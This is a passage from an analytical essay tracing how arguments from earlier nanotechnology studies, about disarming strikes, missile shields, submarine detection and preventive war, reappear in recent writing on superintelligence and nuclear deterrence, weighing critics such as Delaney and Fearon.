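Unlike Aschenbrenner's passage, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly discusses molecular manufacturing, under the name "atomically precise manufacturing", and cites Drexler's *Nanosystems*. MacAskill and Moorhouse list it as one of several destructive technologies, along with new biological weapons, much larger nuclear arsenals and drone swarms. Ten billion drones the size of a large beetle would take up about 160,000 cubic metres, less than the volume of a large aircraft hangar. Molecular manufacturing could be used to make the other weapons, but most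 of them do not require it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that drones may favour attack as their use spreads, and cite Garfinkel and Dafoe. The citation is surprising, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models the advantage passes to the defender once both sides have invested enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a country with a truly effective missile shield could launch a nuclear first strike without fear of retaliation. For this they cite works on AI and nuclear war, not the nanotechnology studies.

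*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four people at OpenAI, returns to the submarine threat. It supposes that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, which would produce a century's worth of progress by 2040. The last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the US Navy plans would then face sensors 50 years more advanced than anyone had expected it to face by the end of its working life.

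The submarine example illustrates what faster research might mean but does not show that such sensors are possible. Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting dates and list the speed of military research among the main things that AI companies need to help governments understand. They discuss Aschenbrenner's essays elsewhere in the paper but give no source for the example.

Other company leaders have been vaguer about weapons. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In that remark he treats AI as a contest between states but doesn't explain what the winner could do to the loser.

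### Striking before the weapon exists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang moved the danger of pre-emption to an earlier stage. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and to sabotage its AI projects, first by hacking and perhaps later by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Rendall and colleagues list the paper among works on the risk that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or make a missile shield leak-proof.

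Bostrom proposed in 2002 that a coalition use force against a country that refused to regulate nanotechnology. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the countries that are behind in AI attack the one that is ahead. Their targets are also easier to find than a laboratory with an assembler, because the computers that train advanced AI fill very large buildings.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divides this argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is. Delaney uses the United States as the leader and China as the challenger.

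| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The first claim is about what China expects, and Delaney points out that China could be wrong. It might try to stop an American project because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent, even if no AI could disarm China.

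### Could a superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

Delaney thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead before the other side noticed and responded. Governments can keep the computers that control nuclear weapons off outside networks, which makes hacking much harder. Miniature drones might set off small explosions to jam the missiles' launch mechanisms for a while, but they would probably miss some missiles, which could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

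That estimate still allows the drone attack to succeed against most of China's warheads. If 30 of roughly 620 survived, the drones would have disabled 95 per cent. Three independent layers of interceptors that each stopped 90 per cent of the warheads reaching them would then have a 97 per cent chance of stopping all 30. If one warhead in a hundred could fool every layer, the chance would fall to about 72 per cent. Delaney's objection is therefore strong against an attack by drones alone, but would need a further argument against an attack that combines drones with a missile shield.

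Fearon argues that AI could cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only through a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks neither is likely. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, from finding each submarine to making every missile and sensor work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If 5,000 independent steps all had to succeed, an attacker could be 99 per cent sure of the result only if each step failed no more than about once in 500,000 attempts. Backup systems would ease this requirement, but planners would still have to guess how reliable the backups were.

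The defender can also make the task harder in many ways. Fearon suggests decoys, random movements and submarines in large lakes, where enemy vessels could not follow. If a shield could stop every missile, a nuclear power could smuggle warheads into the other country or send them to its ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, partly because it is worried about American missile defence.

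Fearon also disputes the idea that a huge economic lead would bring military control. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade.

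Some of Fearon's remedies would be dangerous. A government that discovered a smuggled nuclear weapon in one of its cities might conclude that an attack had begun. Other remedies would take time that a country months behind in AI might not have. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could be costly and risky. His argument is strongest for large, well-protected arsenals and weaker for a small force like Britain's.

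The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, published an essay with a similar argument about hiding and finding nuclear forces. Advanced AI might detect a submarine from its wake or from tiny changes in water temperature. But AI could also fill the sea with underwater drones that imitate a submarine's sound and movements, or insert false images into an enemy's satellite data. The essay concludes that any decisive lead may be brief and hard to measure, which would discourage a careful attacker.

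None of this can rule out an invention that nobody has thought of. Fearon calls arguments that rely on such inventions "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI can do anything that physics allows, he writes, there is no way to plan against it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They compare people who wonder whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

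That is a good reply to anyone who claims that disarmament is impossible. But it gives no reason to think disarmament is likely, and a government would need much more than a possibility before it risked its own cities. Shulman and Armstrong made their argument independent of nanotechnology by not naming the weapon, but this also made the argument much harder to test.

### Fear of a disarming attack

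Several critics doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power but think the fear that it could might start a war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns that a government might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

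Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell what their rivals' AI can do, so a quick and open race might be safer. Brundage thinks racing encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Their disagreement depends partly on whether competitors would be open.

Rendall and colleagues give two reasons why preventive war might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China would readily attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. Gubrud used the same crisis as his main precedent for the danger of a new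 military technology.

### What survived from the nanotechnology studies

The table compares claims from the nanotechnology studies with later writing on superintelligence. "Without citation" means the later passage cites none of those studies.

| Claim | Later version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing could make dangerous weapons | MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Drexler | Carried over with citation |
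| Abundance could remove reasons for war | Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 essay by Drexler | Carried over with citation, but to a newer work |
| A short delay can be decisive | Shulman and Armstrong apply it to research | Reappears without citation |
| Factories that build factories could overwhelm a rival | Aschenbrenner replaces assemblers with robots | Reappears without citation |
| Mass-produced interceptors could stop retaliation | Aschenbrenner | Reappears without citation |
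| Tiny machines could sabotage nuclear forces | Aschenbrenner agrees; Delaney doubts it | Reappears without citation |
| Sensors could expose submarines | Aschenbrenner; Pruet and colleagues | Reappears without citation |
| Nuclear arsenals could become far larger | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Reappears without citation |
| Nuclear weapons would protect countries that fell behind, at least for a time | Missing from Aschenbrenner's account; Fearon makes a stronger version | Reappears without citation, in the replies |
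| Deep shelters could protect a whole population | Missing from Aschenbrenner's list of methods | Dropped |
| Forces mixed together at sea and in orbit would be unstable | The fear of a first strike now centres on nuclear forces and data centres | Dropped |

A missing citation does not prove unacknowledged borrowing. Anyone looking for a way to stop nuclear retaliation will soon think of finding submarines and shooting down missiles. Governments were arguing about missile defence in the 1960s, and the Scowcroft Commission worried about a breakthrough in submarine detection in 1983. Swarms of tiny sabotage robots are a more distinctive idea, but small military robots also have a separate literature, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study of their use in war.

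Rendall and colleagues trace the disarming claim to recent work on AI: Aschenbrenner, James Johnson's book, a chapter by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and *Superintelligence Strategy*. The oldest of these appeared 22 years after Gubrud's paper, in 2019.
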